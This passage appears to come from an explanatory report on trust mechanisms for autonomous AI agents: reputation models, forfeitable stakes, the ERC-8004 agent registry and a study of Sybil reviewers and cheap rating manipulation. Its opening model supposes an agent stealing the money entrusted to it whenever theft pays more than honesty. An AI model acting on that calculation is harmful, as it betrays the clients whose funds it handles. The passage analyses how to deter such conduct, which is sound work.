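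A simplified version of the model, in which reputation changes very slowly, shows which effect is stronger. Suppose the agent charges a 5% fee, could take everything entrusted to it, and has a discount factor of 0.9. For every 100 it handles, honesty is worth 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 and theft is worth 100. Suppose also that a new identity costs 1,000, and ignore what the agent would earn under it. An agent that handles 1,000 would gain 500 more from theft than from honesty, which is less than the cost of a new identity, so it stays honest. An agent trusted with 10,000 would gain 5,000 more, so it steals. A better reputation makes the agent safer only if its discount factor is above 0.95.

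Gatta and colleagues also compare an agent that can keep its old name with a worse score after stealing with one that has to start from nothing. Other things equal, theft is more tempting for the first agent, because most of a long track record survives one bad rating.

One proposal is a deposit, or stake, that the agent forfeits if it misbehaves. In the example, a stake of half the money the agent handles would remove the temptation to misbehave if tying up the stake cost nothing. If it costs 2% per period, honesty becomes less profitable, so the stake has to rise to 62.5%, and tying it up costs the agent a quarter of its fee. However, somebody has to establish that the agent misbehaved before taking its stake. This is easy if the money is gone, but a lazy guess at an address is as hard to prove as it would be under any other penalty.

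### What agent registries contain

ERC-8004, a blockchain standard, already gives each agent a public identity and lets clients post public ratings of it. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected all its registrations and ratings on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 and looked for Sybils, which are accounts that appear independent but belong to one operator.

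| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no valid ratings once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of faking or ruining a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

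Anyone except an agent's controllers can rate it, even without having hired it, and the ratings have no fixed scale. If an agent has *n* ratings with mean *m*, one new rating of *(n + 1)τ − nm* moves its mean to any target *τ*. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings and a mean of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that mean down to zero. The identities can also be transferred, so a buyer could see a record that a previous owner earned.

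The standard's designers warn against using the unfiltered average. They expect clients to select trustworthy reviewers and expect other services to compute better scores, but Xiong and colleagues found that the systems for rating reviewers don't exist yet. The study's data also come from the standard's first few months, when most registrations were placeholders, so they are better evidence of how easy manipulation is than of how a busy market would behave. In CoopEval, reputation recovered much less of the gain from cooperation than contracts did, which is some reason for caution even about accurate records.

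The standard allows reviewers to attach proof of payment to a rating but doesn't require it, so a buyer could ignore any rating without it. Fake reviews would then cost more, but an operator can pay itself and lose only the transaction fee. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends tying each agent to a verified person or company, so that endorsements from one operator's many agents aren't mistaken for endorsements from separate customers.

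This is harder for agents than for people. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that systems for proving that an account belongs to a unique human rely on biometrics or social connections, and neither works for software that anyone can copy almost for free. It suggests fingerprints of the underlying model, statements from operators, or stakes as possible substitutes. A fingerprint would reveal little about the data-cleaning supplier, since a careful operator and a careless one can run the same model. With a statement from the operator, the buyer would at least know which company to stop buying from if the addresses turn out to be guesses.
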